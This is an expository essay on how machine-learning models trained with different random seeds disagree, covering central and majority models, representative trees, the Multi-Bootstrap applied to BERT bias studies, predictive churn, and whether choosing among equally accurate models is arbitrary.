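On average, two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Jordan trained for 128 passes disagreed on 519 of the 10,000 test images. If disagreements on different images were independent, the chance that two models agreed on every image would be at most $e^{-519}$, or less than one in $10^{225}$. Nobody could then find the most common set of predictions by training models and counting, because in practice no set would come up twice.

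### The model closest to the others

The central model avoids this problem because it doesn't need any pattern to repeat. If $P(h')$ is the probability that the procedure produces model $h'$, the average distance of model $h$ from the family is

$$D(h) = \sum_{h'} P(h')\,\text{Dis}(h, h')$$

where $\text{Dis}$ is the disagreement rate. The central model is the one with the smallest $D(h)$. In practice, someone trains a number of models, compares every pair, and keeps the model with the lowest average.

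Each pair of the four linear classifiers disagrees on 50 of the 100 points. If all four are equally likely, they have the same average distance, 37.5%, and none is more central than another. If the procedure returns model a for 97 of every 100 seeds and each of the others for one, model a has an average distance of 1.5% and the others 49.5%. Model a is then both the most common and the most central. The most common model is always the most central when all pairs are equally far apart.

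A central model may not be much more typical than the rest. In the CIFAR-10 example, if models' answers to different images were independent, a model's average distance from the others would be about 519 images, varying between models with a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{519}$, or about 23. Even the most central of 100 models would probably disagree with another model on more than 450 images, so choosing it would be little better than taking the first model trained.

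In a family with two clusters, the central model usually lies in the larger one. It describes the family better than the mean does because it behaves like many of the models, but it doesn't show that the other cluster exists.

### The majority pattern

The majority pattern gives each case the answer that most models give. On each of the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), three of the four equally likely classifiers agree, which makes the majority pattern (−, +, +, −). This pattern is right on all 100 points, although each classifier is right on only 75. No linear classifier can produce it, because no straight line separates the two + groups from the two − groups.

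The majority pattern has the smallest possible average distance from the family because it disagrees with as few models as possible on each case. Suppose that a share $m$ of the models is in the minority on some yes-or-no case. A randomly drawn model differs from the majority with probability $m$, and from another randomly drawn model with probability $2m(1-m)$. Since $m$ is at most one half, the second probability is between one and two times the first, so a random model is on average at most twice as far from the others as the majority pattern is. For the four classifiers, the average distance is 37.5% for a random model and 25% for the majority pattern.

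| | Each model 25% of seeds | Model a 97%, others 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering + on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 25%, 75%, 75%, 25% | 1%, 99%, 99%, 97% |
| Most common pattern | Four-way tie | Model a |
| Central model | Four-way tie | Model a |
| Majority pattern | (−, +, +, −), 100% accurate | Model a's pattern, 75% accurate |

The perfect accuracy in the first column depends on the models making different mistakes. Once more than half of the seeds produce model a, the majority makes model a's mistakes too. (Deploying a majority vote raises questions of its own, which come later.)

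### Different distances, different central models

The disagreement rate counts every case equally, but some cases may matter more than others. Suppose that group (1,1) has a weight of 70% and each of the other groups 10%, and that the four classifiers are again equally likely. Model a is the only one that answers + on (1,1), so its average distance is 60%, compared with 30% for each of the others. If the models and their probabilities stay the same but (1,1) has a weight of 10% and the other groups 30% each, model a becomes the central model, with an average distance of 30% compared with 40% for each of the others.

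Which model is most typical also depends on whether we compare decisions or scores. The two models that score an applicant at 0.49 and 0.51 fall on either side of a bank's threshold of 0.5. If a third model gives 0.99, the first model is the odd one out by decision, but the third is the odd one out by score. Hsu and Calmon point out that measures of disagreement based on decisions can change when only the threshold changes. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.6, the first two models would both refuse the applicant, and the third would be the odd one out by decision too.

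Two models can also make similar decisions for different reasons. This is easy to study with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a tumour is larger than four centimetres, and the results determine its prediction, so anyone can see which variables it uses. A random forest combines hundreds of trees, which gives researchers a ready set of models to compare. The same procedure grows every tree, but each tree gets a different random sample of the data and also differs in other random choices.

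Banerjee, Ding and Noone (2012), in *Identifying representative trees from ensembles*, proposed choosing the tree with the smallest average distance from all the others. They defined the distance between two trees in several ways, including how many variables appear in only one of them, how differently they group patients, and how far apart their predictions are. They then grew 500 trees to predict which of 1,507 kidney cancer patients would have only part of the kidney removed.

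Each distance measure gave different trees as the most representative. The two most representative by variables both used tumour size, age, high blood pressure and other illnesses. One of the most representative by patient grouping also used sex and marital status. The two most representative by predictions both used tumour size and age, but one also used high blood pressure, while the other used other illnesses. If a doctor wanted to know which facts about a patient influence the choice of surgery, the answer would depend on the tree.

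### What a representative tree achieves

How similar two decision trees are in structure can be almost unrelated to how often their predictions agree. Weinberg and Last (2019), in *Selecting a representative decision tree from an ensemble of decision-tree models*, split each of six large datasets into slices and grew one tree from each slice, using two tree-growing methods. They measured the distance between trees in two ways, by the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another and by how often their predictions differed. Across the combinations of dataset and method they tested, one distance accounted for between 0.15% and 77% of the variation in the other.

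The structurally most representative tree was only slightly more accurate than a randomly chosen one. On average, it was more accurate than 64.5% of the trees for one method and 52.4% for the other, compared with 50% expected for a random choice. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the tree that did best on validation data. Weinberg and Last conclude that either is a good choice, but someone who only wants accuracy doesn't need to look for the most representative tree.

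*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of summarising a forest, on 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. One was to pick the tree closest to the others in the variables it used, with more weight on questions near the top. On the real data, this tree matched the forest's use of variables better than any other summary. But when the task was to predict a number, its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's. In one simulation, where only eight of 100 variables mattered, the chosen tree used all 100 and had a median of 671 questions, so it explained the forest poorly even though it was one of the forest's own trees.

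A representative tree can also be built instead of chosen. One method assembles a new tree from questions that occur in the forest, adding a question only if it brings the new tree closer to the others. Like the majority pattern, the result may not be a model that the original procedure would produce. Mairhöfer and colleagues found that these artificial trees were consistently the most compact summaries, with two to five questions in the simulations, but often weren't the closest to the forest's predictions.

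### One representative for each cluster

If a family has several clusters, it makes sense to take one model from each. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) did this with forests of 500 trees in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*. They grouped the trees into one to ten clusters based on which variables each tree used, took the most representative tree from each cluster, and averaged the predictions of those trees. In two simulations and on 19 real datasets, using more representatives generally brought the average closer to the forest's predictions and to the correct answers.

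Much of this gain came from averaging. When Kronziel and colleagues drew trees at random from the whole forest, small groups often did worse than the representatives, but larger groups did nearly as well. Careful selection therefore matters most when someone can keep only a few models.

The clustering itself made a clearer difference when an artificial tree represented each cluster. In the simulations, trees built from clusters of similar trees usually matched the forest better than trees built from random clusters. On the real data, they often matched the forest better too, but they didn't consistently predict the right answers better.

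Similar methods exist for sets of equally good models. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) groups models by how they explain their predictions and keeps those near the centre of each group. It chooses the number of groups using a score that is high when models are close to others in their own group and far from the nearest other group. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (2023) instead looks for extremes, repeatedly adding the model that differs most, on average, from those already selected. The choice between these methods depends on whether a person wants to see what is usual in each group or how far good models can differ.

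Both methods can use only the models that someone has found. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) notes that researchers usually use a sample to represent the whole set because listing every good model is infeasible, and that quantitative comparisons of sampling methods are lacking. A model at the centre of the sample may not be at the centre of the set. Even for forests, finding representative trees takes many trees. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, the trees they selected from a forest of 250 overlapped by 54% to 100% with those they selected from a forest of 1,000.

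### When a typical model exists

A family has a typical model if people agree on which differences matter, the models form a single cluster by that measure, and the cluster is narrow enough that swapping one model for another changes little. A family can still have a typical model if it includes a few outliers, like the two in *PolyPythias*, though they can pull the average away from the typical result.

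A family of models can meet these conditions for one purpose but not for another. After long training, Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers had almost equal true error rates, so nearly any of them was typical in accuracy. But even a central model would disagree with the others on hundreds of photographs, so none was typical in its individual answers. The six-layer grammar models fail an earlier condition, because a model that follows one rule can't be typical of those that follow the other.

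Checking whether the models form a single cluster takes more training runs than most developers perform. If a tenth of the seeds lead to a second cluster, a developer needs 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

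## What can one trained model show about the procedure that made it?

Finding out whether a family of models has a typical member can take dozens of training runs, and most researchers have only one. A researcher might test a single language model, find that it associates doctors with men, and conclude that training on ordinary text produces this association. The test is evidence about that model, but the conclusion about training also depends on what other seeds would have produced.

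### A sample of one

Let $L(s)$ be the score of the model trained with seed $s$, and let $\theta$ be the average score over the whole family. If someone picks the seed at random, the expected value of $L(s)$ is $\theta$. A single run therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the family's average, meaning one that is not systematically too high or too low. How far off it is likely to be depends on the variance between seeds. The usual estimate of that variance from $n$ runs, with average score $\bar{L}$, is

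$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L(s_i) - \bar{L}\big)^2$$

With one run, both the sum and $n-1$ are zero, so the formula gives no answer.

Suppose a training procedure returns each of the four linear classifiers for a quarter of its seeds, and a researcher wants to know its average accuracy on group (1,1). The average is 75%, because only model a gets this group wrong. A single run gives either 0% or 100%, so the estimate is always wrong by at least 25 percentage points, even though it is unbiased. Testing the same model on 10,000 more points from the group would give the same accuracy and would not reveal any uncertainty.

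If a share $p$ of a procedure's models behave in a certain way, a randomly drawn model has a probability $p$ of doing so. Seeing the behaviour in one model therefore rules out, at the usual 5% level, only values of $p$ below 5%. If all of $n$ runs show it, the lower limit rises to $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 55% for five runs and 89% for 25.

### From one BERT to twenty-five

Sellam and colleagues released 25 BERT models in 2021, which let researchers make claims about BERT's training procedure without training the models themselves. Each training run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Their accompanying method, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates how far an average over these models is likely to be from the average over all possible seeds.

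It extends the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary with new data by repeatedly resampling the data in hand. For 25 models and a test of 60 questions, the steps are:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 questions from the 60 in the same way.
3. Score each drawn model on the drawn questions, and average the scores.
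4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 1,000.
5. See how widely the new averages spread around the original one. If 95% of them are within 0.05 of it, the margin of uncertainty is about 0.05 in either direction.

If researchers have fine-tuned each BERT model several times, they average over those fine-tuning runs in the third step.

Drawing seeds and questions separately matters because the 1,500 answers are not independent. All 25 models answer the same 60 questions, so one hard question or one poor model affects many answers. Resampling the answers as if they were independent would usually give too narrow a margin.

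The method's mathematical guarantee holds for large numbers of seeds and test cases, and the method can fail badly with very few. If a researcher draws twice at random from the four classifiers, with replacement, both draws have the same score on group (1,1) with probability $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$. Every resample then gives that same score, so the method reports no uncertainty. With 25 draws, the chance that all the scores match is below 0.1%, and the average is typically within about nine points of the true 75%.

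### Paired and unpaired comparisons

Researchers often want to know whether a change to the training makes a difference. In a paired design, they apply the change to each existing model and compare the result with the model it came from. The Multi-Bootstrap then uses the same drawn seeds and test cases for both sides. If $A$ and $B$ are the average scores without and with the change, the variance of the difference is

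$$\text{Var}(B - A) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

If models that score high before the change also tend to score high after it, the covariance is positive, so the difference is less uncertain.

In an unpaired design, the second group of models is trained from scratch, so its models have no natural counterparts in the first group. The method draws the seeds for each group separately and treats them as unrelated. If researchers compare the 25 models with a single published model, they can report where it falls among the 25, but they can't tell how much other models from that model's training procedure would vary.

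Sellam and colleagues used both designs to study gender bias. They trained systems on top of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between how strongly a system linked each occupation with a gender and the actual share of men and women in that occupation, with 0 meaning no relationship.

The treatment was to train BERT on sentences in which the researchers had randomly swapped "he" and "she". They trained each of the 25 models for 50,000 more steps on this text, and trained 25 new models on it from scratch.

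| Comparison | Average bias score, first group | Average bias score, second group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models and the same models after extra training (paired) | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Models with extra training and models trained from scratch (unpaired) | 0.256 | 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |

The p-value here is the share of resamples in which the second group was no less biased than the first. The extra training clearly reduced bias on average, but the study doesn't establish that starting from scratch reduces it further.

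Comparing only one model of each kind could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. The original models' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 and the treated models' from 0.0 to 0.4, while accuracy hardly varied. A researcher who compared an original model that scored 0.2 with a treated model from another seed that scored 0.4 might have concluded that the treatment made BERT more biased.

Ignoring either source of uncertainty would also have been misleading. When Sellam and colleagues resampled only the seeds in the second comparison, the p-value fell from 0.132 to 0.005, which most researchers would take as strong evidence. When they resampled only the occupations, it fell to 0.053. The small number of occupations therefore seems to have caused more of the uncertainty than the seeds, and adding occupations might have helped more than training more models.

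### When the noise exceeds the effect

The Greek fine-tuning project described earlier shows what can happen when researchers leave the check until late. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw no improvement in accuracy and treated this as a problem with the training data for several weeks. They built five more datasets before they reran one procedure with new seeds. The 7.7-point range they found overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

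The error margin that researchers usually report covers only the chance involved in which questions are on the test, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. For a test of 1,000 questions, that margin was ±3.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos judged the variation between runs to be roughly twice as large. They calculated that it would take about 11 runs of each procedure to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

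Those figures depend on a standard deviation of 4.4 points, estimated from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the required number of runs could be several times smaller or many times larger. The three runs were enough to show that the single-run comparisons were unreliable, but too few to measure how unreliable they were.

One accuracy result did hold up, a 6.9-point difference associated with a second phase of training. The difference is smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds, but it came from a comparison across 15 separately trained models. A permutation test, which checks how often shuffling the models' labels would produce a difference this large, gave a p-value of 0.0008. Researchers can therefore learn about one feature of training from runs that differ in other ways, as long as enough of them share that feature.

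Other effects were so large that the seed hardly mattered. Before fine-tuning, the model reasoned mainly in Greek on none of 1,000 Greek questions. After fine-tuning, its typical reasoning was entirely in Greek with all three seeds, and the median length was between 132 and 152 words, down from about 1,000. One run would have been a good guide to both changes, but the other two were needed to confirm this.

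### Which stage of training causes a behaviour?

A language model is pretrained on a vast amount of text and then fine-tuned, and each stage has its own random seed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked which stage gives models cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people.

They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The score, which can be at most 1, is positive if the model's answers shift the way people's do and negative if they shift the other way.

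Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds for each combination. The table shows some results for OLMo on one set, alongside its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Extra weight on negative information | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
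| Sensitivity to how a choice is worded | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| MMLU accuracy | 45% | 46% | 45% |

These are some of the least stable biases. For 21 of the 32, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.10, although many of those scores were close to zero. Still, a researcher with only the third seed would have reported that fine-tuning gave OLMo a human-like preference for the status quo, while results from either of the other seeds would have suggested the opposite.

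To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues compared the models' full sets of scores. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means more distinct groups, grouping by pretraining got 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Pretraining therefore had the clearer effect, but even the pretraining groups overlapped heavily. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other teams had fine-tuned.

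The experiment varied the seed of fine-tuning but not of pretraining. It shows that much of the bias pattern comes from the particular pretrained model, but another OLMo, pretrained on the same text with a new seed, might have a different pattern. This is a serious possibility because much of the variation in the BERT models' gender bias came from the pretraining seed. To attribute the biases to the pretraining text or method, someone would have to repeat pretraining with different seeds as well.

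### Using the epochs of a single run

Repeating a large training run takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate what other seeds would do with less of it. Jordan's calibration formula does this from one run for accuracy on tasks with two possible answers. To estimate differences between groups of people, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, propose saving the model after each epoch, a complete pass through the training data, and treating the saved versions as if they came from separate runs.

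Their main task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained small networks with one hidden layer for 300 epochs, and measured how differently each network treated men and women:

$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta \text{TPR}| + |\Delta \text{FPR}|\big)$$

The first term is the difference between the sexes in the share of high earners the network correctly identifies. The second is the difference in the share of lower earners it wrongly labels as high earners.

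The gap depended mostly on the order of the most recent training examples. Across 50 runs with the same data order but different starting weights, the gaps rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when the runs had the same starting weights but different data orders. When Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 saved models with different histories on the same sequence of batches, the models' gaps soon became similar.

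Each epoch reshuffles the data, so it acts much like a new draw. The researchers compared the gaps from epochs 100 to 300 of one run with the final gaps from 200 separate runs. For any gap size, the share of models with a smaller gap differed between the two groups by at most seven percentage points. The single run therefore gave nearly the same distribution of gaps with a small fraction of the computation.

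The shortcut works because recent batches quickly overwrite this property, so it should fail for properties that become fixed early in training. A six-layer grammar model that has learned one rule could keep it for many epochs, which would hide the fact that other seeds lead to the other rule. The shortcut may also fail for individual decisions, since Summers and Dinneen found that varying only the starting weights made image classifiers disagree as much as varying the data order did. Many procedures also make smaller weight changes towards the end of training, which would make late epochs more alike than separate runs. A language model that passes through its data only once has no later epochs to compare.

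### Making variants of a trained model

Another shortcut is to change the weights of one trained model. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) do this with dropout in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*. They randomly remove parts of the network, or multiply its weights by random numbers close to 1, and keep the variants whose loss is within a chosen margin of the original's.

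For linear regression, one can work out how much this costs. If each weight $w_j$ has a probability $p$ of being set to zero, its variance is $p(1-p)w_j^2$. The weights vary independently, so their contributions to the squared error simply add up. Compared with a model in which every weight is multiplied by its average factor, $1-p$, the expected increase in total squared error is

$$p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

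where $x_{ij}$ is the value of variable $j$ for case $i$. A small $p$ keeps the increase small, so most variants should stay within the margin. Hsu and colleagues also prove a looser limit for neural networks.

On six small datasets, making a variant with dropout was about 29 to 306 times faster than training another model. The variants also usually disagreed more than retrained models did at the same margin. On two of the datasets, retraining produced almost no conflicting decisions, but dropout produced many.

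That greater disagreement is useful to someone exploring the set of equally good models, because any sample of the set can miss conflicts, but it doesn't make dropout a good substitute for new seeds. The training procedure may never produce most of the variants, so they could disagree more or less than models within the family do. With larger networks, the method can also miss very different solutions, because every variant starts from the same trained weights. Hsu and colleagues suggest training a few models from different seeds and applying dropout to each.

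### How many models are enough?

How many models a researcher needs depends on what they want to estimate. Two models are enough for an unbiased estimate of the expected disagreement rate, and sometimes for a precise one. If the predictions of Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers on different images are independent, the number of disagreements between a single pair would typically be within about 5% of the average.

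Measuring how much a family's models disagree about one person takes many more models. If 30% of the models would refuse an applicant, the share that refuses them in a sample of ten has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. In a sample of 250, it is still about 3 points.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested how well a limited number of models can measure such divisions. For each case, they calculated a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority. They first created artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to classify better than by tossing a coin. The conflict ratio should be 0.5 for that half and 0 for the other.

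They then trained decision trees with varying settings and seeds, and found that variety in the training data mattered more than the number of trees. When 10,000 trees all learned from the same 8,000 examples, they agreed far too often on the coin-toss cases. When 200 trees each learned from their own random resample of 800 of those examples, they came much closer to the right ratios.

Another test compared the method with a program that finds every good tree of a certain simple type. On COMPAS, the program found more than two million trees. For 52.0% of people, at least two of those trees disagreed. In a sample of 500 trees, the figure was 48.0%.

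These results are encouraging, but a "small" set here means hundreds of models, which is practical for decision trees but rarely for large neural networks. In the experiments on varying the data, Frohnapfel and colleagues also counted trees as comparably good if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. Such a wide margin allows more conflict among the trees.

Their warning about fixed training data applies to a broader question than the effect of the seed. The data are part of the training procedure, so a tree trained on other examples belongs to a different family. A researcher who wants to know what this procedure could have produced is right to keep the data fixed, but doing so gives too much confidence about whether anyone could reliably classify a person from data of this kind.

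### Testing the model in use

A hospital that has bought a diagnostic model needs to know how that model performs on its patients, and can test it directly. It often doesn't need to infer anything about the training procedure, because how models trained with other seeds perform doesn't affect the answer. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of test patients and from how future patients may differ from them.

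A scientist who compares two training methods needs to know about the models each method could produce, including those nobody has trained. A single run can therefore be good evidence about the model it produced but poor evidence about the method. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had only wanted a model to release, they could have tested the one that scored 68.7 and discarded it. But that score was a misleading measure of what their procedure usually achieves.

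The hospital's advantage lasts until someone retrains the model, because the new version is another draw from the training procedure, often with new data. Predictive churn is the share of cases on which the old and new versions give different decisions. It has the same formula as the disagreement rate, but it compares a model with its replacement.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured churn in neural networks on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. To imitate a small update, they compared a model trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it. To imitate a large update, they trained the first model on only half the data. They also trained several versions of the original model and listed the cases where those versions disagreed.

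| Dataset | Cases on the list | Changed by small update | Share of those changes on the list | Changed by large update | Share of those changes on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| HMDA (mortgages) | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

The models' overall performance hardly changed, so the usual score would not have revealed the changed decisions. On the credit data, the list of disputed cases caught 85% of them after the small update, while a random list of the same length would have caught about 5%. After the large update, the list of disputed cases caught fewer than half, so a company that keeps such a list still needs to test the new model.

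Watson-Daniels and colleagues also prove that replacing one randomly drawn model with another from the same procedure doesn't reduce churn on average. This applies when nobody has inspected the two models. Comparing their outcome patterns with those of other runs may show that one is a better choice.

If a bank retrains with a new seed on the same data, the expected churn is its current model's average distance from the family, so the central model also has the lowest expected churn. If a procedure returns model a of the four classifiers for 97 of every 100 seeds, a bank that starts with model a can expect 1.5% of its decisions to change, while a bank that starts with model b can expect 49.5% to change. The choice of model matters little when no model is much more central than the others, as with the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

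## If the scores tie, is the choice of model arbitrary?

Suppose a bank has to use one of the four linear classifiers to decide on loans, with + meaning approval. All four are 75% accurate, and if training was equally likely to return each of them, none is more central than the others. The bank uses model b, which refuses everyone in group (1,0), although they would all have repaid. Models a, c and d would have approved them. An applicant from that group could call the bank's choice arbitrary, for these reasons:

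1. The candidate models tie on the criterion for selecting one.
2. No other reason favours one of them.
3. The candidates decide some cases differently.

The choice of model is arbitrary if the first two premises hold, and it matters if the third holds as well. Models from different seeds nearly always satisfy the third. Whether they satisfy the first two depends on how the developer selects a model. Developers can often find good reasons to reject some candidates, but the usual selection rules seldom leave only one, so chance decides among those that remain.

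### Arbitrary, random and picked

A choice is arbitrary here if no reason favours it over the alternatives. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the word more narrowly, for "a completely unconsidered decision", perhaps one that nobody knew they were making. They contrast it with a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance. By their definition, a developer who trains once with the software's default seed and deploys the result chooses arbitrarily. The choice would be random if the developer had considered the alternatives, decided that a lottery was appropriate and then drawn a seed.

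Both developers could end up with model b. The second has a reason for holding a lottery, as a housing office might if it had more equally needy applicants than homes. By choosing randomly, that developer can answer a charge of carelessness, but still has no reason to prefer model b to model a.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, don't think the word "arbitrary" applies. They follow Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. All four classifiers serve the bank equally well, so none is arbitrary in this sense. But the applicant objects to the choice among the four, and a bank can have a good reason to use one of them without having any reason to pick model b in particular.

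Philosophers described this situation long before it came up in machine learning. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper for *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, a special issue of *Social Research*. By their definition, people choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" (quoted by Sunstein in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*). They pick when they have no such preference but have to take something, like a shopper faced with identical cans of soup. Picking is rational here because a shopper who waited for a reason to prefer one can would end up with none.

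*The Concept of Picking* says that a person who picks falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons, and it distinguishes this from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. It concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A developer who deploys the first model trained has picked it, and can justify the decision to pick but not the particular model that resulted.

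Models differ from soup cans because a lot can depend on which model the developer takes, but that alone doesn't make picking irrational. Someone who must open one of two doors, and has no clue which one hides a prize, can do no better than pick. But a developer can usually examine the models before deciding, so the second premise is hard to defend if nobody has looked for differences.

A developer who looks for reasons to choose one model may also find reasons that conflict. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses cases in which a person has reasons for each option, but those reasons don't settle which one to choose. For example, one model might treat men and women more equally, while another treats young and old people more equally. A developer might have no overall reason to prefer either model, even though they don't tie in any ordinary sense.

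### Ties and undetectable differences

The four classifiers tie exactly, because each misclassifies a quarter of the population. More often, two models have slightly different true error rates and nobody can tell which is better. Black and colleagues count models as equally accurate if the difference is "functionally indistinguishable", such as 97.8989% against 97.8990%, and add that the threshold may depend on what the model is for.

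A small difference can be very expensive to detect. The true error rates of Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers had a standard deviation of about 0.033 points, so two of them typically differ by $\sqrt{2} \times 0.033 \approx 0.047$ points, or 470 mistakes in a million photographs. To find out which is better, a developer can test both on the same images. Only the images that exactly one model gets right help to separate them, and these are at most about 5.2% of the total, because that is roughly how often such classifiers disagree. If $D$ is this share and $d$ is the true difference, an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about

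$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,D}{d^2} = \frac{7.8 \times 0.052}{0.00047^2} \approx 1.8 \text{ million}$$

test images. The usual test set has 10,000.

There is therefore a reason to prefer one of these models, but the developer doesn't know it. Given what the developer knows, the choice is as arbitrary as it would be in an exact tie. More data of the same kind could eventually settle this choice, though no amount of it would separate the four classifiers. Collecting that data may not be worth the trouble, and the developer may sensibly choose without it.

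### Underdetermination

The applicant's argument resembles an older one in the philosophy of science, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Any finite set of observations fits more than one general theory, so the observations alone can't determine which theory to accept. The same problem arises for a trained model, because it has to give answers for cases outside its training examples.

Some philosophers argue that machine learning can't be free of social and ethical values. Sterkenburg examines Gabbrielle Johnson's version of this argument in *Values in Machine Learning*. Johnson argues that because the data don't determine the conclusion, the people who design a learning algorithm must rely on further principles, such as a preference for simplicity. On Johnson's view, justifying those principles involves social values, so no clear line separates the principles from the values.

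Sterkenburg thinks this is too quick, because some of the further assumptions can be justified by accuracy alone. For example, in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits. They knew that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts, so they designed the network to detect the same features everywhere. There are also general proofs that if the set of possible models is limited enough and the training sample is large enough, the model with the fewest training errors will probably be close to the best in the set. Even if someone keeps asking for deeper justifications until none is left, it doesn't follow that the remaining assumptions must rest on values.

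But Sterkenburg also finds choices that such reasons don't settle, including how to set the starting weights and how to measure error during training. These choices are "epistemically unforced", a phrase from the philosopher Wendy Parker, meaning that the aim of getting things right doesn't determine them. Designers often choose what is convenient to compute.

Underdetermination therefore doesn't establish the second premise by itself, because several models may fit the data equally well while knowledge of the subject gives a reason to prefer one of them. This knowledge helps most with large decisions, such as the choice of architecture. Knowledge of images can give a reason to choose one kind of network over another, and knowledge of the network can give a reason to choose a certain range of starting weights, but neither gives a reason to prefer one random draw from that range to another.

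### Keeping the best validation score

The most familiar way to choose among seeds is to train several models and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are examples held back for this purpose. One model usually does score higher than the rest, which appears to contradict the premise that the scores tie.

How much the rule gains depends on how much of the variation in scores is real. Suppose a developer trains 100 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose scores on 10,000 images have a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected model will look better than average by

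$$2.5 \times 0.149 \approx 0.37 \text{ points}$$

The share of the variance that reflects real differences between the models is $(0.033/0.149)^2 \approx 0.05$. On average, the same share of the selected model's apparent lead is real:

$$0.37 \times 0.05 \approx 0.02 \text{ points}$$

On a million new photographs, the selected model would make about 180 fewer mistakes than the average model, which would make 55,800. If the developer knew which of the 100 models was truly the best, choosing it would avoid about 800 mistakes, a gain of 0.08 percentage points. Between two of the models, the one with the higher score is truly better about 57% of the time.

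The score is therefore only a very weak reason to prefer the winner, and the choice still depends mostly on which photographs happen to be in the validation set. Suppose the bank choosing among the four classifiers draws 100 validation cases at random and gets 31 from group (1,1), 25 from (0,1), 24 from (1,0) and 20 from (0,0). Model d now has the best score, 80%, because it is wrong only about (0,0). The bank would deploy it, and all the mistakes would fall on people in the group that happened to have the fewest validation cases.

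The rule works much better when models really differ in quality, as Jordan's fine-tuned BERT-large models did. The first premise is false for a training procedure that produces such models, and a developer has a strong reason to reject the bad runs. But several good runs may remain, and their scores may not distinguish them.

### Searching for a fairer model

The second premise fails if the models differ in some other way that matters. Black and colleagues suggest that developers write down a "meta-rule", a list of requirements besides accuracy with a justification for each, and consider only models that meet it. Their example for a loan model requires it to be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly the same chance in each demographic group of identifying someone who would repay.

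The requirements should concern the behaviour people want. A bank that wants similar approval rates for two groups may not get them by removing an objectionable input, because a model can often reach the same decisions from other information. A developer could exploit this by searching for a model that preserves an unwanted disparity without using any objectionable input. Requirements are more convincing as reasons for choosing a model if the developer sets them before seeing which candidates meet them.

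American law gives lenders a further reason to search. Under the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a practice that falls disproportionately on a protected group, even unintentionally, is unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less disparity. If an equally accurate model with smaller disparities exists, a lender may have trouble defending the one it used. Black and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to have a lender or employer use one equally accurate model instead of another. Someone who would have got a loan under the rejected model therefore can't complain that the search deprived them of something they were owed.

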